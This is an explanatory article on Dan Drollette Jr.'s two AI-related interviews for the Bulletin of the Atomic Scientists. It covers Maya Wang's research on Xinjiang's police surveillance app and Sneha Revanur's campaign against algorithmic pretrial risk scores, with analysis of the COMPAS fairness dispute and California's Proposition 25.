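# Dan Drollette Jr.'s interviews on AI risk for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

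## Who Drollette is and which AI interviews are his

Dan Drollette Jr. is a science writer and the executive editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists ("the Bulletin"), a magazine and website on man-made threats to humanity. He conducts many of the magazine's interviews, and two of them relate to artificial intelligence. In September 2022 he published a conversation with Maya Wang, who investigates Chinese state surveillance for the rights organisation Human Rights Watch. In January 2024 he published one with Sneha Revanur, a college student who campaigns for AI regulation and had founded Encode Justice, a youth group on AI policy now called Encode. Both women spoke from their experience in this work, and neither is an AI scientist.

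### The Bulletin and the Doomsday Clock

Albert Einstein and a group of University of Chicago scientists founded the Bulletin in 1945. The Chicago scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic weapons, according to *Время беспрецедентной опасности* ("A time of unprecedented danger", 2023), the Russian text of that year's Doomsday Clock statement. In its own history, the Bulletin calls its beginnings an "emergency action" after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The founders wanted to involve fellow scientists in shaping national and international policy, and to help the public understand what the bombings meant for humanity.

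The Bulletin's founders expected other inventions like the bomb to follow. Eugene Rabinowitch, a co-founder and Manhattan Project veteran, worried about the "Pandora's box of modern science". Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's executive director, explained his concern in *Rachel Bronson's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016). That idea gave the magazine a reason to take on new subjects as they appeared. Its website now has sections for nuclear risk, climate change, biosecurity and "disruptive technologies", and most of its AI articles appear in the last section.

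Coverage of AI grew quickly after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In June 2023 John Mecklin, the editor in chief, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the recent public warnings about AI would be useful if they led governments to take the downsides seriously and start writing rules. His interviewer pointed out that a Bulletin writer had criticised AI developers for sounding the alarm about systems they had worked on, although the Bulletin's own founders had done much the same with the bomb. That September the magazine published an issue on AI, with an introduction written by ChatGPT-3.5 on Mecklin's behalf, according to its newsletter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). A year-long series began in October 2025. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI Power Trip* (2025) describes it as a study of how AI developers are gaining control of government, information, energy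 and the military-industrial complex. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, helped fund the series.

The Doomsday Clock, the Bulletin's best-known product, dates from 1947. It shows how close the organisation judges humanity to be to global catastrophe, which is represented by midnight. The countdown to zero comes from the language of nuclear explosions. Each year the Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets the clock, using its judgement rather than a formula, after consulting a Board of Sponsors that in 2023 included ten Nobel laureates.

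On January 27, 2026, the board moved the Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest yet. In *Looming Threat of Nuclear Weapons, AI and Climate Crisis Move Doomsday Clock*, a radio interview about the change, Harris said the Clock had been reset 27 times since 1947, so in most years it has not moved. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board's reasons included fast-growing investment in AI and the use of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in critical processes despite lingering doubts about their accuracy. But the Clock gives one reading for all dangers combined, so it does not show how much of the 85 seconds is due to AI.

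### Drollette's career and his job at the magazine

Drollette came to the Bulletin from general science journalism. According to his member profile at the American Society of Journalists and Authors, ASJA's *Dan Drollette Jr*, he has filed stories as a foreign correspondent from every continent except Antarctica, for outlets including *Scientific American*, *New Scientist*, *Science*, *Technology Review* and the BBC's website. A Fulbright fellowship took him to Australia, where he lived for four years. He also spent three years editing the online weekly of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. His book *Gold Rush in the Jungle* (2013) is about the race to find and protect rare animals in Vietnam. He has a journalism degree from the University of Missouri and a master's in science writing from New York University.

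The profile gives his specialties as physics, wildlife biology and renewable energy technology, not AI, so he asks about AI as an experienced generalist. He was previously the Bulletin's deputy editor, according to an older biography, Carnicelli Literary Management's *Dan Drollette, Jr*. He had become executive editor by September 2022, when the Wang interview appeared. Mecklin, who was above him on the masthead, was retiring by June 2026 after 15 years, Salon (2026) reported.

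Judging by the magazine's contents, Drollette, its executive editor, takes charge of whole themed issues, writes introductions explaining their themes, and interviews some of the people they are about. X-MOL, an online index of journal articles, lists the magazine's contents from January 2023 to March 2024. In that period, Drollette introduced issues on renewable energy, the standoff between China and Taiwan, near-misses and close calls, climate change, and what ordinary readers can do about global threats. He interviewed the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon about the ozone hole, the writer Eric Schlosser about nuclear accidents that almost happened, Robert Oppenheimer's biographer Kai Bird, and the climate journalists Emily Atkin and Jeff Goodell. Revanur is the only person in that listing whom he interviewed about AI.

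The September 2023 issue on AI falls within the same period, but Drollette has no byline among the eight articles that X-MOL lists for it. Mecklin wrote the introduction and conducted the issue's interview, with the military technology expert Paul Scharre. Drollette has covered AI occasionally, when it came up in an issue on another subject.

### The two interviews, in order of date

The first interview appeared in the September 2022 issue, whose theme was "the brave new world of the high-tech surveillance state". In his introduction, Drollette cited recent events in Russia and China as the inspiration. He wrote that surveillance had expanded greatly in both countries in a short time, and that it was expanding elsewhere too. "The high-tech surveillance state is not restricted to China", which the Bulletin files under disruptive technologies, is about mass surveillance, the routine monitoring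 of whole populations, here through cameras, face recognition and linked databases. AI is what makes it possible to watch so many people at once.

Drollette did two more interviews for that issue, and readers looking for his work on AI may come across both. One was with Michel Paradis of Columbia University's law school, on smart devices and "the loss of the right to a private self". Paradis warned of "a kind of surveillance capitalism", in which companies profit from watching their customers, and the two also discussed laws, agreements and technical fixes that might preserve democracy. The other was with Farida Rustamova, an independent Russian journalist who spoke over Zoom from an undisclosed location. The newsletter that announced the issue, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Brave New World of the high-tech surveillance state* (2022), does not mention AI in its summary of either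 interview. The Paradis interview is borderline, since smart devices are hard to separate from the software that sifts their data, but his subject was privacy law.

The second AI interview is "Interview with Sneha Revanur, 'the Greta Thunberg of AI'", a nickname that Drollette credits to *Politico*. It came out on January 15, 2024 and opened the magazine's 80th volume, on pages 3 to 8. The issue's theme was "What you can do to turn back the hands of the Clock". The board was due to announce the Clock's new setting on January 23, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) made the whole issue free to read beforehand. The Clock then stood at 90 seconds to midnight.

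Drollette explained why he interviewed Revanur in *Interview with Sneha Revanur, "the Greta Thunberg of AI"* (2024). Every year, he wrote, the Clock announcement brings a flood of comments from despairing readers who ask what they can do. So the editors looked for people who were acting, at any scale, against any of the threats the Bulletin covers. The same issue had the climate campaigner Bill McKibben on what individuals can achieve together, and the California congressman Ted Lieu on how to influence an elected official. Revanur was included as an example of effective activism, and her subject happened to be AI. She talked about biased algorithms in the courts and about catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes or enables harm on a very large scale.

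The two interviews differ partly because they are sixteen months apart, with ChatGPT's release in between. When Wang spoke to Drollette, public discussion of AI was still largely about face recognition and automated decisions. By the time Revanur spoke to him, chatbots were widely used and newspapers were discussing AI as a threat to human survival.

Searches of the Bulletin's site turned up no other AI interviews by Drollette, and none from 2025 or 2026. The archive may contain one, but his recent issues have focused on other subjects. The Bulletin's November 2026 issue, which he edited, opens with his introduction on President Trump and the future of climate science.

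Drollette was again the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *July 2026* issue, which is about doomsday films and was his closest work to AI that year. *Introduction: Doomsday and the movies* (Drollette, 2026) presents essays on the best films, and perhaps some of the worst, about nuclear risk, climate change, biological threats and AI. The contributors judge the films as art and ask whether any of them raised public awareness or moved people to act, which is close to the question behind the issue that includes Revanur.

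### Interviews by Drollette's colleagues

People other than Drollette conducted the Bulletin's interviews with the leading AI scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Lucien Crowder (2017) interviewed Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, about *Slaughterbots*, a short film Russell had initiated in which tiny drones recognise faces and kill. Russell said that the necessary AI was "basically available" and that a wartime crash project could probably produce such weapons in less than two years. In October 2023 the science writer Susan D'Agostino interviewed Bengio, the founder and scientific director of the Montreal institute Mila (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists newsletter, 2023). *'AI Godfather' Yoshua Bengio* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) covers taboos among AI researchers and why top experts disagree about the danger.

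Other colleagues have talked to people who use AI or deal with its effects. Thomas Gaulkin, for example, interviewed Jibran Ilyas, a campaign volunteer who used AI to help swing an election in Pakistan, according to the Bulletin's listing. For his work on AI, Drollette talked to people more like Gaulkin's interviewees than Crowder's or D'Agostino's.

### What the question-and-answer format does to a quotation

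The Revanur interview is edited, although its layout, with a name in front of each turn, makes it look like a transcript. According to a note at the top, the editors condensed the conversation for brevity and clarity. This is ordinary practice, and Salon attached nearly the same note to its 2026 interview with Mecklin. An editor may have tidied a sentence, joined two answers or dropped a whole exchange, and the reader cannot see where.

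In his introduction, Drollette quotes a line about how Revanur's friends used to see her as someone who "skips class and goes to D.C. sometimes". The line does not appear in the questions and answers in the version that Encode reposted on its website, so it seems that either the magazine or Encode cut that exchange. The editing is more visible in Crowder's interview with Russell, where square brackets enclose words the editors supplied and dots mark places where Russell's sentence breaks off.

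So the printed words are good evidence of what Revanur was willing to have published under her name. But she may have discussed other objections or risks at length on the call that don't appear in print.

Revanur refers to 2022 as "last year" and was already in her second year of college, which puts the call in the autumn of 2023, some weeks or months before publication. When she speaks of what has happened "over the last year", she means roughly the first year of ChatGPT. The editors attached numbered notes to several of her factual claims, each giving a reference or a comment, but the claims still need checking against the original sources.

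## Maya Wang on high-tech surveillance in China and elsewhere

Maya Wang was a senior China researcher at Human Rights Watch when Drollette interviewed her. Her staff page now lists her as deputy director of the organization's Asia division. According to the Bulletin's newsletter, Wang explains in the interview how she learned about China's mass surveillance of ethnic minorities, and how that surveillance could be "a taste of what is to come elsewhere".

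Wang had talked about her research that May in *China's Surveillance State*, a podcast from the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group. Co-host Walter Shaub asked her how far surveillance reaches in China, what the police do with it and what happens to the people they single out. Her answers show in detail what she thought four months before the Bulletin published Drollette's interview with her.

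### Drollette's introduction and a later article by Wang

In his introduction to the issue, Drollette treated surveillance as part of a wider loss of freedom. He wrote that Vladimir Putin was taking Russia back to "the bad old days of Stalin's Soviet Union". The Kremlin had expelled foreign journalists, shut down independent newspapers and websites, and made it a crime to call the "special military operation" in Ukraine a war. These measures require very little advanced technology. Drollette's examples are about political power, which Wang also emphasizes.

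The rest of the issue covered topics beyond Russia and China. Ishan Sharma argued that democracies should respond to the surveillance state by putting their own affairs in order and leading by example. Ahmed Banafa wrote about people who inject microchips under their skin to pay at the checkout, and asked whether this was a harmless whim or a first step towards control.

Wang returned to the magazine in May 2023 with a four-page article, *The future of technology*, written with two colleagues then at Human Rights Watch: Frederike Kaltheuner, the director for technology and human rights, and Amanda Klasing, who ran its work on American democracy. The article is easy to confuse with Drollette's 2022 interview because it carries Wang's biography, but the Bulletin's listing names only Wang as his interviewee. Wang, Kaltheuner and Klasing (2023) took the idea in the interview's title further.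 They argued that American media increasingly present the technological rivalry with China as a simple battle between democracy and authoritarianism, although people in both countries live under constant surveillance and find it harder to hold anyone to account for abuses. They propose five steps for the United States.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also lists a Drollette interview under "Disruptive Technologies" and "Interviews" without giving its title. It may be his conversation with Michel Paradis about smart devices. It is unlikely to be the one with Wang, which the magazine files under "Analysis".

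### How Human Rights Watch took a police app apart

Wang's best-known research concerns Xinjiang, a region in north-west China where roughly 13 million of the 22 million residents are Uighurs or other Turkic Muslims. In February 2018 Human Rights Watch used procurement documents to report on a police data system there, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). While looking for more information about it, Wang found the publicly downloadable phone app that officers use to communicate with the system.

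In May 2019 the organisation published its findings from the app as *China's Algorithms of Repression*. Wang explained the method in a question-and-answer piece released the same day (Human Rights Watch, 2019). She first sent the app to the organisation's director of information security, who extracted the Chinese phrases in its code, including "religious atmosphere", "package delivery" and "arrest". Without context, Wang could not tell how the phrases fitted together. Human Rights Watch then hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin. Neither Wang nor the company's engineers could read both the code and the Chinese, so they worked through it together.

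Neither of them could understand some of the terms. The app listed "followers of Six Lines" as suspicious, and a contact in Xinjiang had to explain that these were religious scholars whom the authorities considered a threat. Another phrase turned out to mean people who had gone on an "unofficial Hajj", a pilgrimage to Mecca outside the state-organised trips.

The team also had to show that the app was real. Every app carries a digital certificate that works as its developer's signature, and this app's certificate belonged to Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering. The signature matched the one on another of the company's apps, which Wang's team found on a Chinese government website. The company was a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, the state-owned military contractor that had developed the IJOP, according to the procurement documents.

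Cure53 and Wang could read the app's instructions to officers in its code, which Wang compared to getting hold of a police manual. They never logged in to the app or connected to its server, so they could not learn how many people each instruction had caught. Human Rights Watch relied on interviews with people from Xinjiang to learn about the effects.

### From collecting data to detaining people

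The IJOP collects information from cameras, some with face recognition and night vision, and from petrol stations, schools, housing compounds and street checkpoints. At some checkpoints, people walk through "data doors", which secretly record the identifying numbers of their phones. The system also receives records of parcel deliveries and of gas and electricity use.

People collect much of the remaining information. China regularly sends a million government employees to stay as "guests" in the homes of Turkic Muslims, with orders to report signs of religious feeling or unusual thinking, according to Human Rights Watch's *Data Leviathan* (2019). These visits may explain how the app can record whether somebody avoids the front door. The platform links all this information to each person's national identity number.

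The app then gives officers many grounds for suspicion, including 36 "person types" and 51 network tools, among them WhatsApp, Telegram and the virtual private networks that people use to get around Chinese censorship. Residents can also attract attention by using too much electricity, giving enthusiastically to a mosque, driving someone else's car or letting a phone go silent for days. Wang told POGO that the authorities had a list of 26 "sensitive" countries, including Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia, and that a phone call or money transfer to one of them could be enough to raise suspicion.

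When the system finds a match, it alerts a nearby official, who goes to investigate. The official may question the person and search their phone, then enters the results in the app and notes whether the case needs more work. Police can send anyone they still find suspicious to a political education camp, without charge or trial, or to prison. Those who remain free may be unable to pass a checkpoint because the computer rates them as untrustworthy or because a relative is in a camp. One Uighur who knew the system from his time in Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that he once typed in a friend's identity number and the app displayed "immediate arrest".

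The app also monitors the police. It scores officers on how well they carry out their tasks, and their supervisors can see the scores. *Data Leviathan* suggests that this system eases officers' consciences, because filling in a form is routine work and a program elsewhere decides whom to arrest.

By Human Rights Watch's 2019 count, Chinese authorities have detained a million or more Turkic Muslims, but nobody outside the government can say how many of them the IJOP picked out. Wang told Shaub that the surveillance systems had not vetted everyone in the camps, and that there was some evidence officials had quotas to meet, such as a hundred people from a village of 5,000.

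### How much of this is AI

The IJOP that Wang examined depended on AI for some of its inputs, such as face and number plate recognition. Its rules for deciding who was suspicious were mostly simple enough for a clerk to apply. If someone grew a beard, for example, the police investigated. Wang called the system crude and labour-intensive. Chinese researchers who build such systems have complained that officers collect data carelessly and that different companies' products do not work together.

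The system's poor quality did not protect the people in the camps. Wang explained that the police never had to answer for "wildly inaccurate claims", so people could lose their freedom over a false alarm as easily as over a correct one. In her account, a weak system did great harm in Xinjiang because a powerful state acted on its results, whereas many warnings about catastrophic AI risk start from systems that become very capable. In *The robots are watching us*, an essay on face recognition, Wang (2020) wrote that people used to worry about "Terminator-type" robots dominating humanity, but that humans were instead being turned into automatons with little freedom to decide what they do.

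Better AI does make surveillance less work. Wang explained that an officer looking for one person used to have to watch hours of video. Newer camera systems turn the picture into something closer to text, with labels for colours, objects, vehicles and directions of movement, so police can in principle search a whole city's footage for someone in a red shirt walking north. Searching files has become easier too. *Data Leviathan* points out that earlier security services could have built an archive as large as Xinjiang's but would have had to comb through it by hand, which limited them to selected targets.

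Outside Xinjiang, Chinese police surveillance starts with the identity number that every citizen needs for long-distance trains and many other services. A system called Police Cloud adds personal data ranging from supermarket memberships to health records. By 2022 the police also wanted software to predict crimes, including political ones, from patterns in people's movements and relationships. Wang warned Shaub that much of the talk about prediction came from companies' marketing.

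China has since gone further in this direction. The National Endowment for Democracy (2025), a foundation funded by the US Congress, describes "city brains", which combine a city's data streams and which the authorities may use to quell protests before they begin. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC), covers new reporting on private companies that develop tools for the government to profile individuals in depth and even predict what they will do. How well the predictions work is still in doubt. "China's AI-Powered Surveillance State", an October 2025 article in the Journal of Democracy, concludes that the party-state still cannot tame human unpredictability.

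### Surveillance in democracies

The title of Drollette's interview is right to include "elsewhere", because Chinese surveillance equipment has spread abroad. Chinese companies had sold state surveillance systems to more than 80 countries by 2022, the journalist Josh Chin said in the Boston Globe's *A warning from China's surveillance state* (2022). Wang (2021) gave Ecuador and Kyrgyzstan as examples of buyers in *China's Techno-Authoritarianism Has Gone Global*. Ideas have also travelled to China. Wang told Shaub that the Chinese police took much of their inspiration for predictive policing from the United States and Britain.

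American police were already using face recognition widely when Drollette spoke to Wang. In another episode of the same podcast, POGO's *The Continuous Action*, Jake Laperruque estimated that at least a quarter of police departments could run face recognition searches, and that over half of American adults had a photo in a database those searches might use.

More recent evidence points to wider use and weak control. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) keeps a running list, *News & Commentary about Surveillance Technologies*, that includes an April 2026 article on New Orleans police who kept using live face recognition despite a city law. Another article from that month reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests resulting from police reliance on the technology. In January 2026 the ACLU reported that shops were secretly using face recognition to spot "persons of interest", including for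 the government. The ACLU campaigns against these practices, so its list records abuses and doesn't measure how often the technology helps solve crimes.

Police also use equipment designed for other purposes. UW Information School's *Society + Tech initiative leads lively talk on privacy, surveillance* (2026) describes a talk by the researcher McLemore about cameras in San Diego that were not designed for policing. The technology did not work properly, but the police department found it could use the cameras for surveillance. McLemore said companies sell to the police because "they always have money and they always want technology".

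Still, there is a strong case that China differs in kind, much of it from Wang and her own organisation. People in Xinjiang cannot challenge the system's findings about them. Lawyers will not take their cases, and those in the camps never see a court. Wang told Shaub about an elderly woman who was jailed for six years for attending a prayer session after her neighbour died. Elsewhere in China, the police need no warrant to collect personal information and face little outside scrutiny, according to *An Invisible Cage*, a press article that quotes Wang. China has a privacy law that Chin called one of the world's strictest on its face, but it has "huge carve-outs for state security".

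Americans have more ways to challenge surveillance than people in China do. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that people have an expectation of privacy in the location data that phone companies hold about them. When New Orleans police broke a city law on surveillance, an independent organisation could report it. The known harm is also much smaller in the US, where the ACLU counts about a dozen wrongful arrests, than in Xinjiang, where a million people have been detained. These figures measure different things, and face recognition has surely led to some wrongful arrests in the US that nobody has traced, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

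Wang's position is compatible with most of this. In a later podcast, NüVoices' *A conversation with Maya Wang on the future of China human rights*, she said the hardware matters less than the political and legal system behind it. She also spoke of "growing authoritarianism in the US itself". If she is right about the hardware, democracies are protected by their courts, their press and their willingness to obey their own rules, and New Orleans is a small example of a government breaking its own rules. So the title's warning is best read as being about what would happen if a government that already had the cameras stopped obeying judges. It would be an exaggeration as a description of the United States in 2026.

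### What might restrain it

Wang wants laws that tightly regulate surveillance by both governments and companies, and that let a government gather information only when this is "necessary and proportionate". The phrase comes from international human rights standards and means that the state must have a legitimate goal, be unable to reach it without the data, and intrude no more than the goal justifies. Recording every phone that passes a checkpoint would be very hard to defend on those terms.

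*Data Leviathan* proposes that a large group of governments adopt strong surveillance standards, so that breaking them becomes shameful, even though Human Rights Watch did not expect Beijing to accept them. The standards would restrict the bulk collection of personal data, regulate the state's use of DNA, face images and voice samples, control exports of surveillance technology, and require public audits of machine-learning tools that affect basic rights. The model is the 1997 treaty against landmines. China, Russia and the United States did not join it, but the essay argues that by 2019 few governments would admit to using landmines.

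Software, however, is much easier to hide than landmines, which leave wounds and craters that outsiders can find. That makes it harder to shame governments for using it. Human Rights Watch could study the IJOP app only because it was open to the public. Wang told Shaub that her team had been "lucky" because officials in Xinjiang didn't think anyone was looking and so had hidden little.

Pressure on suppliers may work better because they have customers and shareholders abroad. Wang called for export controls and for sanctions on the Chinese officials responsible, including visa bans and asset freezes. In February 2019 the American manufacturer Thermo Fisher Scientific announced that it would stop selling human identification technology to Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau.

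## Sneha Revanur on biased algorithms in the courts

Sneha Revanur was one of the youngest people in the January 2024 issue, which was for readers who ask what they can do about the Doomsday Clock. In his introduction, Drollette noted that she had founded Encode Justice at 15 and had since made a *Time* magazine list of influential people. Her age was relevant because, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) wrote in its newsletter, today's teenagers will inherit whatever AI exists now.

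### From San Jose to 900 members

Revanur grew up in San Jose, in Silicon Valley. Her parents are software engineers, and her older sister works in tech. Her parents joke that she is trying to regulate them. She told Drollette that Encode Justice would not exist if she had been born anywhere else. The people around her thought an app or a machine-learning model could fix any problem in society, and she used to think algorithms were perfectly objective.

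Revanur said she could have given the group a name hostile to technology, but she wanted to express the idea of building justice into systems from the beginning. She wanted the name to encourage people to act, rather than to despair of technology or try to stop it.

Revanur started the group in the summer of 2020 with 20 or 30 Californian pupils, many of them from her own school or others nearby. By the time of the interview it had about 900 members in 30 countries, all in high school or college. The printed text doesn't make clear when the group grew. In one answer Revanur seems to say that it already had 900 members after its first campaign, in November 2020. In another she attributes its success to the "absolute explosion of interest" in AI over the previous year, which is more plausible given how small the group was at the start. The editors may have run two periods together when they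 condensed the conversation. A profile of Revanur in The Hindu also gives the figure of 900, but the number appears to come from the group itself.

Drollette had heard that young people felt too powerless to act, and he asked Revanur whether she was unusual on campus. She said she wasn't. AI used to seem abstract to people her age, she explained, but now algorithms choose which jobs to show them and screen their applications. Cameras with face recognition can track where they go, and an algorithm may assess them if they stand trial. She gave no figures for hiring or cameras but was much more specific about the courts.

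### ProPublica's study of COMPAS

Revanur stopped believing that algorithms were neutral when she read an investigation by ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, into a risk assessment algorithm. Such software scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. She told Drollette that the algorithm was twice as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants as for white defendants.

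The software was COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), from a company then called Northpointe and now called equivant. Staff fill in a survey with the defendant, usually within a day of the person's arrival in jail. Barenstein (2019) reports in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the survey has more than 130 questions and that the formula behind the score is secret. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

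In 2016 ProPublica's reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and searched public records for later arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines a reoffender as someone with a new arrest within two years, not counting traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court hearing. The reporters calculated error rates for 7,214 people, treating both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending.

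They then calculated two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the algorithm had marked as medium or high risk. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who had a low score.

| ProPublica's results | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

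Revanur's "twice as likely" is a fair rounding of the 1.9 ratio in the first row. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants.

The finding has held up against two criticisms of the method. Northpointe objected that ProPublica should not have grouped medium scores with high ones. ProPublica replied that the gap grew when it counted only high scores, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as white ones to have a high score. Barenstein, an economist, later found a mistake in the data. The reporters had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up, but only if they had not reoffended, which left 998 too many reoffenders. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but did not change the false positive rates, since those count only people who did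 not reoffend.

### Why ProPublica and Northpointe can both be right

Northpointe answered ProPublica with a 37-page critique. Its main defence was that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, and the last row of the table supports this. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 41% of white defendants and 37% of Black defendants did not reoffend, so by this measure false alarms were slightly more common among white defendants. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* blames statistical errors for what it calls "a false conclusion of racial bias".

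The two sides divided the same wrong predictions by different totals. ProPublica worked out what share of the people who did not reoffend had a bad score, while Northpointe worked out what share of the people with a bad score did not reoffend. The two methods give different results when the groups have different base rates, that is, when a larger share of one group reoffends.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the exact relation. Let p be a group's base rate. Let PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, be the share of people marked high risk who do reoffend, and let FNR be the false negative rate, or miss rate. The false positive rate is then

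FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose an algorithm has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In one group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the algorithm marks 300 of them as high risk. Those 300 are 60% of everyone it marks as high risk, so it marks 500 people in total and is wrong about 200. Those 200 are 40% of the 500 people who do not reoffend.

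In the other group the base rate is 0.3, so 300 people reoffend, and the algorithm correctly labels 180 of them high-risk. It also gives that label to 120 of the 700 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of only about 17%. The algorithm is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders, yet people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk if they belong to the group with the higher base rate.

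Broward County had the same kind of gap. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Barenstein's correction lowers these figures to 43% and 30%, but the gap remains. Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ, an imperfect algorithm with equal precision for both groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues reached the same conclusion at about the same time.

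*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about scores that express a probability. Unless prediction is perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate, such scores cannot meet three conditions at once: they are equally accurate as probabilities for both groups, reoffenders in both groups get the same average score, and non-reoffenders in both groups get the same average score. The theorem also applies to human estimates of risk, so going back to human judgement would not remove the conflict.

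A court therefore has to decide which kind of equality it wants. A judge may reasonably want a score to mean the same thing for every defendant. But a defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the chance of being wrongly labeled high risk, which in Broward County was nearly double for Black defendants. An expert quoted by ProPublica thought the score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's. Chouldechova also shows that if a high score brings a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates lead to unequal penalties for people who do not reoffend.

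Both sides also relied on arrests, which are not the same as crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the gap in base rates comes from policing, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups will reproduce that gap. Human Rights Watch (2020) made this argument against risk assessment algorithms in general.

So Revanur's number is right, but by calling it racial bias she took the defendant's side in a dispute about what fairness means. That position is defensible when a score can keep someone in jail, but readers of the interview would not learn of the dispute.

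### What Proposition 25 would have done

Revanur founded her group to fight Proposition 25, a measure on California's ballot in November 2020. She told Drollette that in nearly all pre-trial cases, the measure would have replaced cash bail, which defendants pay to get out of jail before trial, with an algorithm "very similar" to COMPAS.

California's legislature had already passed a law to end cash bail, Senate Bill 10, in 2018. The bail industry forced a referendum that put the law on hold until voters decided whether it should take effect. The industry wanted a "no" vote, as Revanur did.

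Revanur's "all pre-trial cases" is too broad, because the new system would have released most people arrested for misdemeanours without a score. According to the state's official analysis, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 25* (2020), jails would have released them within 12 hours. Staff would have had 36 hours to assess nearly everyone else, using an algorithm's score and other information. They would generally have released low-risk people and kept high-risk people in jail until their first court hearing. A judge could then have released the high-risk people or, if the prosecutor asked, considered holding them until trial.

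Her comparison with COMPAS is also loose. According to the text on LegalFix, the law told the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, to keep a list of validated algorithms, but did not name any itself. *Pretrial Risk Assessment in California* (Harris, Goss and Gumbs, 2019) counted only four counties using COMPAS for pre-trial decisions in 2019, and 17 using a tool from Ohio. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* lists the four tools that the state later validated for its pilot courts, and COMPAS is not among them. COMPAS is rare in pre-trial decisions elsewhere too. The Media Mobilizing Project's *National Tools* found it in just 11 counties across the country.

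According to the Media Mobilizing Project, the Ohio tool is a checklist of seven items, including age at first arrest, missed court dates, employment and drug use, that add up to a score between 0 and 9. A clerk could calculate the score by hand. Researchers at the University of Cincinnati designed the tool in 2009, although Drollette refers in his introduction to "biased AI-generated algorithms".

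Still, Revanur's worry also applies to the simpler tools. They use criminal records too, and Chouldechova's formula holds for both a seven-item checklist and a secret model. StateScoop described two of the other candidates, the Public Safety Assessment and a tool from Virginia, as "generally accepted to be fair", but neither can satisfy every definition of fairness while base rates differ.

But the alternative on the ballot was cash bail, and there is evidence against her on that comparison. The Public Policy Institute of California, a non-partisan research group, looked at arrests in 2015 and estimated that about 142,500 people jailed for two days or longer on misdemeanour charges would have been released within 12 hours under the new law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California voters to decide whether to end cash bail system* (2020). About 3,000 people arrested for felonies would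 have waited up to 36 hours instead of a few. Heather Harris, who co-wrote the analysis, said that more Black and Latino people would go home sooner. But Human Rights Watch expected more detention overall, because judges would have had almost unlimited discretion to hold people and whoever controlled an algorithm could change the score needed for release.

### Who defeated it

Californians rejected the measure by 9,358,226 votes to 7,232,380, or 56.4% to 43.6%, according to GameTimePA's *2020 California Proposition 25* (2020). Revanur's "around a 13-percent margin" is accurate.

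Her group and the bail industry both opposed the measure. By September 2020 the industry had put $9 million into the campaign, the Los Angeles Times reported, slightly more than the $8.3 million that supporters had raised, mostly from a few billionaires. More than two dozen sheriffs opposed the measure because they wanted to keep bail. The American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California and an association of defence lawyers opposed it because they distrusted the algorithms. So did The Bail Project, a charity that pays bail for people who cannot afford it.

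These opponents disagreed about what was wrong with the law. In the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Prop 25*, the president of the California NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the director of a crime victims' group jointly signed the argument against the law. They warned that it would discriminate against minorities and let dangerous people out. Supporters replied that judges, not algorithms, would make the decisions.

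Human Rights Watch's *Californians Vote for Criminal Legal System Reform* (2020) credits the result to a grassroots campaign by community organisations, formerly incarcerated people, civil rights groups and defence lawyers. Human Rights Watch took part in that campaign, so it had a reason to play down the millions the industry spent. The vote totals cannot show which side of this unusual alliance persuaded more people. In a poll a year earlier, 39% of likely voters wanted to keep the law, 32% wanted to cancel it and the rest were undecided, so many people could still be persuaded.

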